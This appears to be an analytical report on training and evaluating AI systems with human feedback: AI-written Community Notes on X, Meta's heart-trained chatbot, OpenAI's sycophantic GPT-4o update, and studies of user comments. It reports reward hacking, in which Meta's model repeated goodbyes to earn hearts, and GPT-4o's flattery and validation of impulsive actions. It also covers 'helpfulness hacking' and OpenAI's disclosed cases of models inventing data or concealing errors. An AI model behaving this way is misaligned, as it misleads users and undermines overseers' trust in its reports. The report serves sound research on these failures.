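Almost half of the suggestions (48.8%) contained nothing checkable. Grok seems to have filtered them quite sensibly. It adopted 37.7% of the criticisms of sources and 31.3% of the edits to wording, but only 4% of the objections to AI and 1.2% of the value judgements. Another Grok model decided whether each rewrite had adopted a suggestion, using X's own instructions, which tell it to answer "no" if in doubt. The exact percentages depend on that model's judgement, but only a very large error could explain the gap between 37.7% and 1.2%.

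### Whether the rewrites were better

On average, the final version of a collaborative note scored significantly higher than the first, and so did the best version. The best version's higher score is weak evidence of improvement, because the highest of several noisy scores will usually beat the first even if the note hasn't improved. Individual notes often got worse before they got better. Notes that went through seven or more versions gained more than those with two or three.

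De and colleagues plausibly credit human feedback for these gains, but there are two other possible causes. X rewrites low-scoring notes more readily, so a draft with an unluckily low first score is more likely to get a second version, and its score would then tend to rise even if the new version were no better. The raters also changed from version to version. Only 40.9% of the people who rated a first version came back to rate the second, and 21.7% rated the fifth. Comparing these notes with ones that Grok rewrote without seeing any suggestions would help separate these explanations.

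The researchers also examined 285 rewrites that adopted at least one suggestion and had scores before and after. Rewrites that adopted a challenge to a claim gained 0.085 points more than others, and the figures for edits to wording (0.081) and comments on X's rules (0.086) were similar. The figure for comments on X's rules is puzzling because a rewrite can't easily adopt the suggestion that the note shouldn't exist, though the category also includes complaints about such things as the note's language. Criticisms of sources, which Grok adopted most often, brought no clear gain, and neither did suggestions that included links or checkable details. A modest benefit could easily have gone undetected in a sample this small, but the result gives little support to the idea that raters reward better evidence.

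Rewrites gained slightly more when they drew on suggestions from people who rated many notes, and slightly less when they drew on suggestions from people with extreme political factors. The second result fits the scoring rule, since a change that pleases only one side mostly alters f_n.

### Why so few collaborative notes appear

Only 1.8% of collaborative notes reached helpful status, which makes a note public. Over the same period, 14.1% of notes that AI accounts wrote without this process reached it, as did 9.0% of notes that people wrote. The 1.8% counts every version of a note separately, so the rate per post would be higher, but not by enough to close the gap. Even if each successful version belonged to a different post, only about 3% of the 10,600 posts would have received one.

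A shortage of ratings probably explains much of this. The median collaborative note had five raters across all its versions, compared with 12 for other AI notes and 23 for human notes. Five is the minimum for a single score, and each rewrite starts without the ratings the previous version had earned. De and colleagues suggest carrying some of that information forward by using people who rated both versions to estimate how everyone else would have changed their ratings.

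The raters were also unusually experienced. They had rated 936 notes each on average, against 252 for people who rated other notes, and 83.3% had earned the right to write notes. Their political factors clustered more at the two extremes, which makes agreement between the sides harder to reach. This is another form of the problem of who responds, because the notes are for everyone but are rewritten to suit a small group of experienced, polarised raters.

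The posts also differ. Of those with a collaborative note, 76.5% had no other note. Such posts may be harder to fact-check or less interesting to note writers. Either would lower the success rate regardless of how well the notes were rewritten, so the 1.8% doesn't establish whether comments help. It does show that a system can respond to comments and still deliver very few messages.

### AI notes and human notes on the same posts

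Li and Bakker built their own AI writer and ran it on X from November 2025 to January 2026. X supplied posts that enough users had flagged as possibly misleading. Grok searched the web and X for evidence, and GPT-5-mini decided whether to write a note. It declined 29.0% of posts as unlikely to mislead anyone and 6.9% for lack of evidence. Further checks caught broken links, excess length and opinionated phrasing. The writer produced 1,614 notes, which X labelled as AI-written. Li and Bakker compared them with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts, using 108,169 ratings from 42,521 people.

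On average, left-leaning, neutral and right-leaning raters all rated AI notes higher than human notes, but the difference was very small among right-leaning raters. In a model that allowed for differences between individual notes and raters, neutral raters gave human notes about 0.79 on a scale from 0 to 1 and AI notes about 0.10 more. The advantage was about the same among left-leaning raters and about 0.01 among right-leaning ones.

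A larger share of the human notes reached helpful status and were displayed (18.0%, against 13.1% of the AI notes), but the human writers had an advantage in timing. The AI writer had to wait for users to flag a post, while people could write whenever they liked. On posts with both kinds of note, 66.0% of the human notes came first. The human notes also had more ratings, with a median of 51 against 22 for the AI notes, and the algorithm lowers the scores of notes with few ratings by pulling them towards zero.

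To deal with this, Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, which left 13,721 ratings of 1,674 notes. The AI notes scored slightly higher, at 0.21 against 0.18. This difference was statistically significant, but the differences in final status were not. The correction can't remove every effect of timing, because someone who reads the human note first may judge the AI note by what they just learned, and the data don't record the reading order.

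The preference for AI notes was small. When the same person rated an AI note and a human note on the same post, the two ratings were equal 71.0% of the time. The AI note was rated higher 15.8% of the time, and the human note 13.2%.

Success rates also depend on which notes are counted. *AI Writers on Community Notes*, by the American think tank R Street, covers 24 AI accounts between September 2025 and March 2026. Among notes that received a verdict, 88.8% of AI notes and 68.5% of human notes were found helpful. The same calculation on Li and Bakker's notes gives about 92% and 81%. This measure doesn't count low exposure against AI writers, but it leaves out the large majority of notes, which never got enough ratings for a verdict.

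The reasons raters ticked suggest why they preferred the AI notes. They were more likely to say the AI notes had good sources (58.2% against 51.2% for human notes) and less likely to call them argumentative or biased (15.4% against 22.3%). The praise for sources had some basis, since the AI's citations averaged 3.48 on an outside 0-to-5 scale of factual reporting, against 3.21 for the sources that people cited. The AI notes were longer and used harder language, at roughly a tenth-grade reading level against a seventh-grade one, but raters ticked "clear" equally often for both.

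Raters who had reservations called the AI notes incorrect about as often as the human ones (24.0% against 22.6%, a difference that could be due to chance). So the AI notes did better on tone and sourcing, but raters didn't notice fewer errors in them. These raters were also more likely to say that an AI note wasn't needed (36.6% against 25.7%), often because it corrected a joke or an opinion.

### Training a model on contributors' ratings

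Li and Bakker's AI writer received no ratings while it worked, though its prompts asked for sources from across the political spectrum. In a 2025 paper with three co-authors from X's Community Notes team, Li and colleagues had proposed a further step, which they call reinforcement learning from community feedback.

Li and colleagues would train a reward model to predict how several different types of contributor would each rate a note, rather than how much people in general would like it. The system would then feed the simulated ratings into the bridging formula to calculate the note's expected intercept, i_n, and use that as the reward. A model that learned to please one side would gain little, because the formula would attribute the extra approval to slant.

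The design is appealing and directly addresses one kind of sycophancy, but the reward is still a prediction of approval. Li and colleagues warn that if helpfulness ratings don't track accuracy perfectly, a model that maximises them could learn to write polished, neutral-sounding notes that are wrong. They call this "helpfulness hacking" and expect the risk to grow as models get better at assembling evidence for nearly any claim. One remedy they suggest is to have one AI criticise a note and another defend it, so that a rater can see the weak points before deciding.

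They have three other worries. People might lose the motivation to write notes if AI writers produced many well-researched ones. A model could settle into a bland style that offends nobody, so they propose rewarding unusual approaches as well as high scores. And AI writers could produce more notes than people can rate. This last worry looks well founded, because De and colleagues later found that the median collaborative note had barely enough raters for a score.

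### Whether approval from both sides means a note is accurate

The bridging formula does not check facts. Any link between its results and accuracy must come from the raters, so it can remove an error only if raters on at least one side notice it and object.

In a hypothetical set of 100 draft notes, 70 are right, 20 contain a slanted error that one side would spot, and 10 contain an error that nobody would spot. If bridging blocks all 20 slanted notes and lets through half of the others, X displays 35 correct notes and five wrong ones. The error rate falls from 30% to 12.5%, but more ratings of the same kind wouldn't lower it further. Bridging also wouldn't have helped the patient with high potassium, since readers of every political view could have missed the lisinopril.

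The most encouraging evidence comes from a study in the medical journal JAMA. CIDRAP's *X's crowdsourced tool to counter COVID untruths mainly accurate, credible, researchers say* reports that a team including an infectious-disease doctor and a virologist assessed 205 notes on COVID-19 vaccines from the year after December 2022. The team sampled these from 657 notes attached to posts and found 97.5% entirely accurate, 2% partly accurate and 0.5% inaccurate (The Washington Times, 2024). However, the notes covered only one well-documented subject, and without a matching sample of rejected notes we can't tell how much of the accuracy was due to the ratings.

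Wu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Crowd*, did include rejected notes. They took 634 health notes that contributors had found helpful and 634 they had found unhelpful, and had GPT-4.1 check whether each note's sources were relevant and whether the note represented them faithfully. Of the helpful notes, 75% passed both checks, compared with 44% of the unhelpful ones. The ratings were therefore related to accuracy, although a quarter of the helpful notes failed at least one check.

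Two human experts reviewed the 89 approved notes that had relevant sources but misrepresented them. They found unsupported claims, distorted details and conclusions that went too far. Wu and colleagues infer that voters often reward fluent writing over factual rigour. That may be true, but they didn't vary the notes' fluency, and raters who never opened the links would have produced the same pattern.

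The 97.5% and the 75% don't necessarily conflict, because a note can be true and still cite the wrong page. In one of Wu and colleagues' examples, a post claimed that the American Heart Association had warned of irreversible heart damage in 90% of vaccinated people. The approved note linked to a general association page on heart disease that didn't mention vaccines. Vaccine experts judging whether a correction was right could reasonably have passed a note like that, but it would fail a citation check.

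*Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) provides more indirect evidence. It reports that 7% of notes with helpful status cited a professional fact-checker, compared with 1% of notes rated not helpful. Contributors were more likely to praise the sources in notes that cited fact-checkers, but also more likely to call them missing or unreliable, so raters evidently judge professional sources differently.

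Contributors' complaints are a poor guide to factual errors. *Fact-check?* (2026) covers 7,944 notes that flagged a problem with posts whose truth users had queried. Among the "not helpful" ratings, 54.3% gave "note not needed" as a reason and 29.4% gave "incorrect". A model trained to avoid such ratings would be penalized more often for notes that raters considered unnecessary than for notes they considered wrong. Some of those notes are unnecessary, such as the ones correcting jokes, but raters could make the same complaint about an accurate note on a popular falsehood.

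Raters don't seem to report more errors on harder subjects either. In *The Laziness of the Crowd* (2026), Wack, Warren and Alam compared the reasons raters gave with how difficult each claim was to check. As difficulty rose, raters complained more often that a note missed key points, but not that it was incorrect. The notes on difficult claims may have been just as accurate, or raters may be able to sense that a note is incomplete without being able to find the mistake.

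Raters catch some AI errors, but blocking a bad note is of limited use if hundreds of people have to see the draft first. CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) describes AI notes that were wrong about whether Donald Trump was currently president, which contributors kept off public display. They also never approved an AI note that wrongly dated a video of that October's No Kings protests to 2017, but screenshots of the draft spread and a US senator repeated the claim.

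It is much less safe to infer that an accurate note will be approved. Wu and colleagues found that 87.9% of 30,791 health notes never collected enough votes for a verdict. Bozkurt, Mosleh and Margetts (2026) interviewed 29 professional fact-checkers for *Fact-checking at a crossroads*, and several thought the need for consensus delayed or blocked notes on polarising subjects. The fact-checkers have a professional stake in the matter, but the scoring rule supports their concern, because a note's intercept stays low if one side rejects it, even when the correction is true.

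Better evidence may do more for accuracy than better ratings. Wu and colleagues also had OpenAI's o3 model find its own sources and write new notes for the posts whose human notes had been approved. Of these new notes, 94% passed GPT-4.1's checks for relevance and faithfulness, compared with 75% of the human notes. Both models come from OpenAI, so GPT-4.1 may miss some of o3's errors. But in a separate comparison of 100 pairs, human annotators preferred o3's note 87% of the time. The system searched widely and ranked what it found, without any training on contributors' approval.

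The JAMA sample dates from 2023, before AI contributors were writing Community Notes. In the first three weeks of May 2026, eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of the notes shown publicly, according to the news site Indicator. The 2023 accuracy rate may not apply to AI-written notes, because a careless human note often looks careless, which helps raters judge it, while an AI note can have a calm tone and a link to Reuters even when it is wrong. None of these studies had experts check a sample of AI-written notes that contributors had approved, although X's public data would make such a sample easy to draw.

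## Live tests and an incident: training a model on hearts and thumbs

Training a note-writing model on contributors' ratings was only a proposal, but Meta and OpenAI have trained chatbots on the hearts and thumbs that ordinary users left. Meta ran a randomised test and published the results. OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT's users, withdrew it within days and explained what it thought had gone wrong. In both cases, the people who tried the new model seemed to like it, even though it had picked up habits its developers didn't want.

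### Why Meta chose hearts

Users of Meta's AI chatbot can press and hold on a reply to give it a heart. Han and colleagues wanted a reaction that had a clear meaning, was common enough to learn from, and correlated with longer-term satisfaction. They also considered thumbs, and they mention other signals, such as whether a user continues the conversation or comes back the next day. They admit that choosing a signal often begins with "vibes" and that checking it comes later.

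The researchers also checked whether new users' first-day reactions were related to retention, which they defined as still being active 8 to 14 days after first using the chatbot. After adjusting for several other differences, such as how many prompts each person had sent, they found that a heart ratio 10 percentage points higher went with 8% higher odds of staying. The same increase in the thumbs-up ratio went with 5% higher odds, and in the thumbs-down ratio with 7% lower odds.

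These differences are small. If 50% of new users stay, 8% higher odds would raise that share to about 52%. The comparison also can't show that replies that earn hearts make people stay, because someone who enjoys the chatbot on the first day is probably more likely both to tap hearts and to return.

### Teaching a model to predict hearts

Only about one message in 1,000 received a heart, so a random sample of a million would include roughly 1,000 with hearts. Han and colleagues therefore oversampled messages with hearts to make up 10% of their million training examples. Each example included up to ten earlier turns of the conversation.

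The reward model, built on a small version of Meta's Llama 3, estimates the probability p that the reply in an example will receive a heart. In training, the penalty is −log(p) if there was a heart and −log(1 − p) if there wasn't, so it is largest for confident mistakes. If a reply did get a heart, the penalty is 0.69 when the model gave p = 0.5 and 4.6 when it gave p = 0.01.

Because of the oversampling, the scores are better for comparing replies than for forecasting how many hearts they will get. Replies from a chatbot not trained on hearts scored 0.022 on average, about 22 times the rate at which replies actually received hearts.

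A heart on a single reply is also harder to interpret than a choice between two replies, since it may reflect the user's mood or something earlier in the conversation. To test how much this matters, Han and colleagues took a public dataset of paired responses and removed one response from each pair. A reward model trained on the remaining responses was only 3% less accurate at picking the better response. This is only partly reassuring, because a label of 0 in that dataset meant that somebody had rejected the response, whereas a missing heart usually means that the user didn't bother to react.

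The reward model was good at predicting hearts. Given one reply with a heart and one without, it scored the one with the heart higher about 85% of the time. Han and colleagues also used it to score ten earlier versions of the chatbot on the same 10,000 prompts. The average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes Meta had seen in how often users gave hearts when it tested those versions. Ten versions is a small sample, but even the lower end of the usual 95% confidence interval is about 0.80.

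Meta could therefore reject a version likely to get fewer hearts before any user saw it. Han and colleagues advise against relying on the score alone, because it mainly captures positive tone. Among the replies that had received hearts, they found some factual answers that users seemed to think were correct. But the reward model was poor at distinguishing factual replies from non-factual ones, so they expected it to help only with tone or style.

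### What happened when Meta trained on hearts

Han and colleagues then trained three versions of a larger Llama 3 model. The reward for all three gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety a weight of 0.3. The weight on predicted hearts was 0 in the baseline version, 0.1 in the moderate one and 0.3 in the aggressive one. During training, the model wrote four replies to each prompt and was updated on the best-scoring one. Meta then randomly assigned users to one of the three versions, each of which answered at least a million prompts.

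| Measure | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on predicted hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Hearts per million replies (live) | about 1,000 | about 1,097 | about 1,280 |
| Average helpfulness score (offline) | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Wrongful refusals on test prompts | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

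The aggressive version received 28% more hearts than the baseline, with a 95% confidence interval of about 19% to 37%. The moderate version received 9.7% more, with an interval of about 1% to 19%. That interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent, although Meta randomised by user and one enthusiastic user may give many hearts. If this raised the variance by a fifth, the moderate result would no longer be statistically significant. The variance would have to be about nine times as large for the 28% result to lose significance.

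According to the paper's introduction, the 28% gain came "while maintaining helpfulness and safety". That is generous, because helpfulness scores fell by 4% in the moderate version and 16% in the aggressive one, and safety violations rose by a little over one percentage point in both. The helpfulness percentages are hard to interpret because a reward model's scale has no natural zero. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the aggressive version's gap of 0.25 points means that annotators would prefer the baseline's reply about 56% of the time, compared with about 52% for the moderate version.

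The most visible change was a more cheerful, "bubbly" tone, with more exclamation marks. The average length of replies stayed within about 2% of the baseline. The rate of heart reactions rose most in role-playing, relationship support and casual companionship. Warmth matters most in those conversations, so the gains may not carry over to a hospital explaining test results or a bank explaining a fee.

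Both heart-trained versions also ended their replies with a follow-up question about half as often as the baseline. When a user said the day was going badly, for example, the baseline ended by asking what was on the user's mind, while the moderate version left out the question and added encouragement and a list of resources. In a medical conversation, this change could affect accuracy as well as tone. An assistant that doesn't ask a patient with high potassium which medicines she takes could miss that she takes lisinopril, which can raise potassium.

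### How the chatbot learned to say goodbye

The aggressive version also began to overuse phrases such as "Bye! Sending Love!" People often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and in Meta's training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have one. The reward model could not distinguish hearts given for the goodbye itself from hearts given because a conversation was ending. Training then made goodbyes more common, including in conversations that weren't ending.

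One heart-trained version answered a greeting by telling the user it had been nice chatting. In another conversation, the aggressive version said goodbye over and over to someone typing gibberish. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means that a model raises its score through a shortcut instead of improving the quality the score was meant to measure. Han and colleagues saw no repetitive goodbyes from the moderate version and recorded it as free of visible reward hacking, although its use of "bye" had nearly tripled.

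For future work, they suggest rewarding predicted hearts only when a reply also has a high helpfulness score. That should avoid rewarding a goodbye in answer to a hello, which no annotator would call helpful. It would be less effective against a reply that is warm and plausible but wrong, since annotators can miss errors too.

The goodbyes were also unusually easy to detect, since anyone can count how often a word appears. Han and colleagues looked for other changes by running a sentiment classifier and reading samples, but they acknowledge that these methods could miss subtler effects.

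### OpenAI's update to GPT-4o

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out a new version of GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. It was noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI, it not only flattered people but also validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the incident, put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week.

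OpenAI watched early usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. That night, the company changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives in every conversation. On Monday, it began to restore the earlier model. The AI newsletter Interconnects notes that the update had changed the model's parameters as well as its system prompt, which helps explain why a new prompt wasn't enough. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a safety report on a later model, says that system prompts are easy to modify but affect a model's output less than further training does.

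OpenAI usually tests many small training changes separately, then combines them into one update. This update changed how the model used feedback, memory and more recent data. The feedback change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI says this signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But it believes the combined changes weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". Users' ratings can favour agreeable replies, so the new signal probably made the shift larger. Memory of a user's earlier conversations also made sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it generally did.

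### Why OpenAI's tests didn't stop the release

OpenAI had several chances to catch the problem. Its offline evaluations, which score a model's replies to a fixed set of prompts, generally looked good. In a small A/B test, users appeared to like the new model. Some of the expert testers who chat with each model before release said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and none explicitly reported sycophancy. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but none of the company's pre-release checks tested for it.

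OpenAI therefore had to weigh favourable numbers against a few people's vague unease. It relied on the numbers, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

The A/B test results were a less independent check on the training than they may have looked. OpenAI's A/B tests track thumbs ratings, choices between two replies shown side by side, and patterns of use. The company had just trained the model partly on thumbs ratings, so a good thumbs score would show that the training had worked, whether or not the replies were better. The other two measures also depend on what users like. The testers were the only people in the process who judged the model's manner by a different standard, and OpenAI now thinks it should have listened to them more closely.

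After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat problems with hallucination, deception or personality as reasons to block a release, even when A/B results are good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its pre-release checks, give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. Future release notes would list known limitations. The first promise seems the most important, because it would let OpenAI hold back a model that users like if testers have doubts about it.

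### Which change was to blame

Some accounts of the incident are simpler than the one in OpenAI's fuller report. Semafor's *ChatGPT’s latest model ‘noticeably more sycophantic’* (2025) says that the problem "seemed to stem from" the thumbs buttons. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* says that OpenAI gave more weight to user satisfaction. OpenAI's first statement similarly blames too much focus on short-term feedback. The company's fuller report is more cautious, describing its explanation as an early assessment in which each of several changes "may have played a part".

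An invented example shows how changes that each look harmless can together favour flattery. Suppose the original rewards favour a candid reply over a flattering one by 4 points, and each of three changes reduces that lead by 1.5 points. After any one change, the candid reply still leads by 2.5 points, and after any two, by 1 point. After all three, the flattering reply leads by half a point. A team that tested each change separately would have found the candid reply ahead every time.

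Developers usually investigate with an ablation, retraining the model several times and leaving out a different change each time, but OpenAI published none. In the invented example, leaving out any one of the changes would have prevented the problem, so there would be little reason to single out the thumbs signal. If the thumbs signal had instead moved the balance by 5 points on its own, leaving out any other change would not have helped. OpenAI's report fits both possibilities.

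Meta's experiment makes it more plausible that the thumbs signal contributed to GPT-4o's sycophancy, since a modest weight on users' reactions was enough to change a chatbot's manner. But Meta used hearts, which people give mostly for warmth, while OpenAI's signal also included thumbs-down ratings, which can penalize a bad answer. Meta's results therefore can't show how much the thumbs signal contributed.

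### What a live test and an incident report can prove

Meta's test is much stronger evidence about cause, because Han and colleagues trained the three versions identically apart from the weight on hearts, and users were randomly assigned to a version. Some of the difference could still come from luck in training, since each version is a single trained model and two runs with the same settings can turn out differently. But luck is unlikely to explain the overall pattern, because both hearts and goodbyes rose with each increase in the weight.

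The test provides much less evidence about whether users were better off. Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because of their link with retention, but they don't report whether the heart-trained versions kept more users. Any effect on retention would probably have been tiny, because the aggressive version gained just 0.028 percentage points in hearts per reply. If the earlier link with retention were entirely causal, and the heart ratio in that analysis also means hearts per reply, that gain would raise the odds of staying by about 0.02%. The live results don't include a measure of accuracy either.

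OpenAI's report contains almost no numbers. It omits how common sycophantic replies were before or after the update, how much users in the A/B test preferred the new model, and how much weight the thumbs signal had. OpenAI also chose what to disclose. Its admissions that it overrode its testers' doubts and had no sycophancy test are more credible than its account of the causes, because they are embarrassing and the company was in a position to know. They also show how a company decided on a release when its users and testers disagreed, which Meta's paper doesn't cover.

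More reports of this kind are likely. Constantin (2026) reports in *“Not solved”: OpenAI discloses six new model incidents* that OpenAI described six cases in which its models invented data or concealed errors, and explained how it would disclose later ones. These disclosures are useful examples, but counting them can't show how often models fail, because a company can report only the failures that somebody noticed.

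Either company could have learned more from its A/B test by taking a random sample of replies from each group, hiding which version wrote each one, and having people or a separate model score them for flattery and factual errors.

### How OpenAI has used feedback since

OpenAI partly did this with GPT-5. It had a grader score the model's replies for sycophancy, using conversations that resembled real ones, and made that score part of the reward in training. On a fixed set of test conversations, the most recent GPT-4o scored 0.145 for sycophancy, the faster GPT-5 model 0.052 and the slower "thinking" model 0.040 (lower is better). OpenAI then checked a random sample of replies from early A/B tests. The faster model's replies were sycophantic 69% less often than GPT-4o's for free users and 75% less often for paying users.

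These drops are large enough that the improvement is probably real. Its size is less certain because OpenAI trained the model on a sycophancy score and then seems to have measured the improvement with the same kind of score. Any flattery too subtle for the grader to detect would remain after training and be missed in the evaluation. The figures are also relative, so they don't show how many GPT-5 replies were still sycophantic.

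OpenAI found that the faster GPT-5 model also gave 44% fewer replies with at least one major factual error than GPT-4o did. GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in many ways, so we can't attribute this improvement to the reduction in sycophancy, but it shows that a less flattering model doesn't have to be less accurate. OpenAI used another model to find the errors, and it agreed with human checkers on 75% of claims.

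OpenAI still used people's preferences to train ChatGPT's router, the program that decides which GPT-5 model should answer each message. It trained the router continuously on how often users preferred each response, when they switched models, and measured correctness. This training can make the router favour the model that people like better, but it can't make either model more flattering.

OpenAI has been less specific about long-term satisfaction. After the GPT-4o incident, it promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily when using feedback. *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says the company has changed how it uses feedback and is improving how it measures usefulness over time, but doesn't explain how. It adds that OpenAI pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, and takes their return as a sign that ChatGPT is useful.

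Return visits have one advantage over an immediate thumbs-up: by the time people come back, they may know whether the advice worked. However, people can also return because a chatbot flatters them, and Meta chose hearts partly because they correlated with return visits. An operator that replaced thumbs with return visits could therefore reward some of the same behaviour.

A more promising change is to test new models on recipients' complaints. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports how the model did on conversations in which users had flagged factual errors by earlier models. Its individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than those of its predecessor, GPT-5.4, but its replies were only 3% less likely to contain an error. OpenAI says this is because GPT-5.5 makes more claims per reply. If, for example, one model made 10 claims per reply and got 10% wrong, and its successor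 made 13 and got 7.7% wrong, both would average about one error per reply, and a reader who wants a reply with no mistakes would hardly notice the improvement.

Flags seem safer in this role than as a direct reward. A separate check decides whether the new reply is accurate, so a user who objects to a correct but unwelcome answer doesn't push the model towards a false one. However, the test covers only the kinds of error that users noticed and reported. OpenAI has kept the test in later releases. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.1 Terra, both have a section on cases flagged by users. The headings in the Astra card's sections on health, hallucinations and alignment don't mention sycophancy, although a test for it could come under a broader heading.

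OpenAI can also now estimate how a model will behave in real conversations before anyone uses it. For GPT-5.5, the company took recent conversations with GPT-5.4, removed identifying details and had the new model rewrite the last reply. Software then labelled the new replies for unsafe content and various kinds of deception. The estimates are rough. GPT-5.5 appeared to fabricate facts more often than GPT-5.4, for example, but OpenAI suspects that removing the identifying details caused false alarms. Even a rough estimate might have exposed GPT-4o's flattery before the April release if the labels had included sycophancy.

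## Offline experiments: learning from comments written in conversation

People who dislike a chatbot's reply often type a comment such as "no, I meant the other account" instead of pressing the thumbs-down button. Public collections of shared conversations contain many such comments. Researchers disagree about how much a model can learn from them, partly because their studies tested different things.

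### Finding comments in ordinary replies

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, studied two collections. LMSYS comes from a site where people compare chatbots, and WildChat comes from people who got free access to GPT models in return for sharing their conversations. The researchers looked for five kinds of feedback in each message after the first. The examples here are invented replies from the patient with high potassium:

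| Kind | What the user does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | Asks again in other words | "I'm asking whether I need to do anything" |
| Correction | Names the mistake and supplies the fix | "You left out my lisinopril" |
| Complaint | Objects without supplying the fix | "That can't be right" |
| Request for clarification | Asks for something the reply lacked | "How high is slightly high?" |
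| Praise | Approves or gives thanks | "Thanks, that's a relief" |

Two of the researchers labelled some of the same conversations and agreed fairly well on the exact kind of feedback (Cohen's kappa was 0.60). GPT-4o-mini did much worse, finding only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 39% of the messages it picked out contained none. Newer models would probably do better, but any experiment that relies on automatic detection starts with some mislabelled comments.

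Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, used GPT-4o to classify messages across WildChat's million conversations. In about 36% of the messages other than opening requests, users retried a request with new guidance, while under 2% of these messages were praise. After the fifth turn, 83% were retries with guidance. The 36% is far above the 8% that Nam and colleagues found among Google's developers, but Jin and colleagues also counted people who were refining their own request, which doesn't necessarily mean the reply was bad.

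Praise can be a poor guide for training a model. Liu and colleagues found that the requests behind praised replies were slightly more toxic than average. When they read these requests, they saw that users tended to praise a model for answering something it should have refused. A model trained to repeat praised replies would learn from those answers too.

### Why the comments looked noisy

Liu and colleagues therefore focused on negative feedback. They had GPT-4o-mini rewrite replies that users had objected to, either by answering the original message from scratch or by revising the old reply using the user's comment. They then trained two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on 20,000 conversations with new replies of one kind or the other.

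GPT-4 scored the trained models on two tests. MT-Bench has 80 short, two-part questions, while WildBench has longer and more complex requests from real users.

| Training data and model | MT-Bench, from scratch | MT-Bench, with comments | WildBench, from scratch | WildBench, with comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS, Vicuna | 6.53 | 6.68 | 28.7 | 24.5 |
| LMSYS, Mistral | 5.87 | 5.86 | 49.0 | 41.5 |
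| WildChat, Vicuna | 6.38 | 6.86 | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| WildChat, Mistral | 5.77 | 6.32 | 51.7 | 31.8 |

Using the comments raised scores in three of four cases on MT-Bench but lowered them in all four on WildBench, where Vicuna fell below the 26.0 it scored before this training.

Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests state what the user wants, so a model that has learned to guess at unstated wishes follows those requests less closely. This seems plausible. Suppose someone asks for a chart and then asks for a label on the y-axis. The revised reply has the label, but a model trained to produce that reply from the first request alone learns to add things that nobody asked for.

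The researchers also used a reward model to compare the new replies directly. Given only the original request, the model scored the comment-informed reply higher in just 19% of LMSYS pairs. With the comment included, the figure rose to only 48%.

### Whether a comment helps a model fix its reply

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that the comments were useful and the scoring was at fault. Without doing any training, they asked a narrower question than Liu and colleagues did, which was whether a model revising a faulty reply is more likely to fix the fault if it sees the user's comment.

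The researchers began with planted errors, so that they knew what was wrong. They took answers by OpenAI's o3 to 500 hard questions, such as coding and maths problems, and had another model insert four kinds of error: reversing a cause and its effect, dropping a crucial detail, swapping a name or number, or inverting a piece of logic. In their example of a dropped detail, a command to delete inactive accounts becomes a command to delete every account. The same model then wrote a short, casual comment explaining the fix. For a more realistic test, the researchers took 1,000 comments from real conversations.

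A large model (Gemini 3 Flash) and a small one (Qwen3-8B) each revised every reply twice, once with the comment and once without. Gemini 3.1 Pro then decided whether each revision had dealt with the comment. Separately, it acted as an AI judge and chose the better of the two revisions without seeing the comment. The last column covers only cases where the revision made with the comment had fixed the problem and the other had not.

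| Errors and model | Fixed without comment | Fixed with comment | Judge preferred the only revision that fixed the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted, large | 86.3% | 95.6% | 54.6% of 205 |
| Planted, small | 49.2% | 80.8% | 80.8% of 574 |
| Real, large | 70% | 89% | 34% of 215 |
| Real, small | 26% | 53% | 54% of 274 |

Comments helped both models, especially the smaller one. Yet the judge often chose the revision that still had the problem, or called a tie. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that models made more stylistic changes when they had no comment, and they think the judge favored those changes.

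They also suspected that a model would struggle to recognise the correction of an error it couldn't find by itself. To test this, they had Gemini 3 Flash judge the small model's revisions of planted errors. It chose correctly 87.7% of the time when it had fixed the error unaided, and 72.2% when it had needed the comment.

Liu and colleagues relied on a reward model and on GPT-4's scores, so they may have underestimated what the comments contributed. But this is unlikely to explain all of their results, because GPT-4's scores rose on MT-Bench and fell on WildBench, and a tendency to overlook corrections wouldn't obviously produce that pattern. The two teams also measured different things, and a comment can help a model repair one reply without helping it write the next one.

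### How much the real conversations prove

The figures for real conversations are much less certain than those for planted errors. Human annotators checked samples of the verdicts on whether a revision had dealt with the comment. Agreement was high for planted errors (kappa 0.81) but weak for real conversations (0.24), so the rises from 70% to 89% and from 26% to 53% are rough estimates.

The measure also favours the comment-informed revision, because it records whether a revision did what the comment asked, and only one of the two models had the comment. If a user "corrects" a true statement and the model changes it accordingly, that could count as a success. This is much less of a worry with planted errors, because the researchers knew the right answer.

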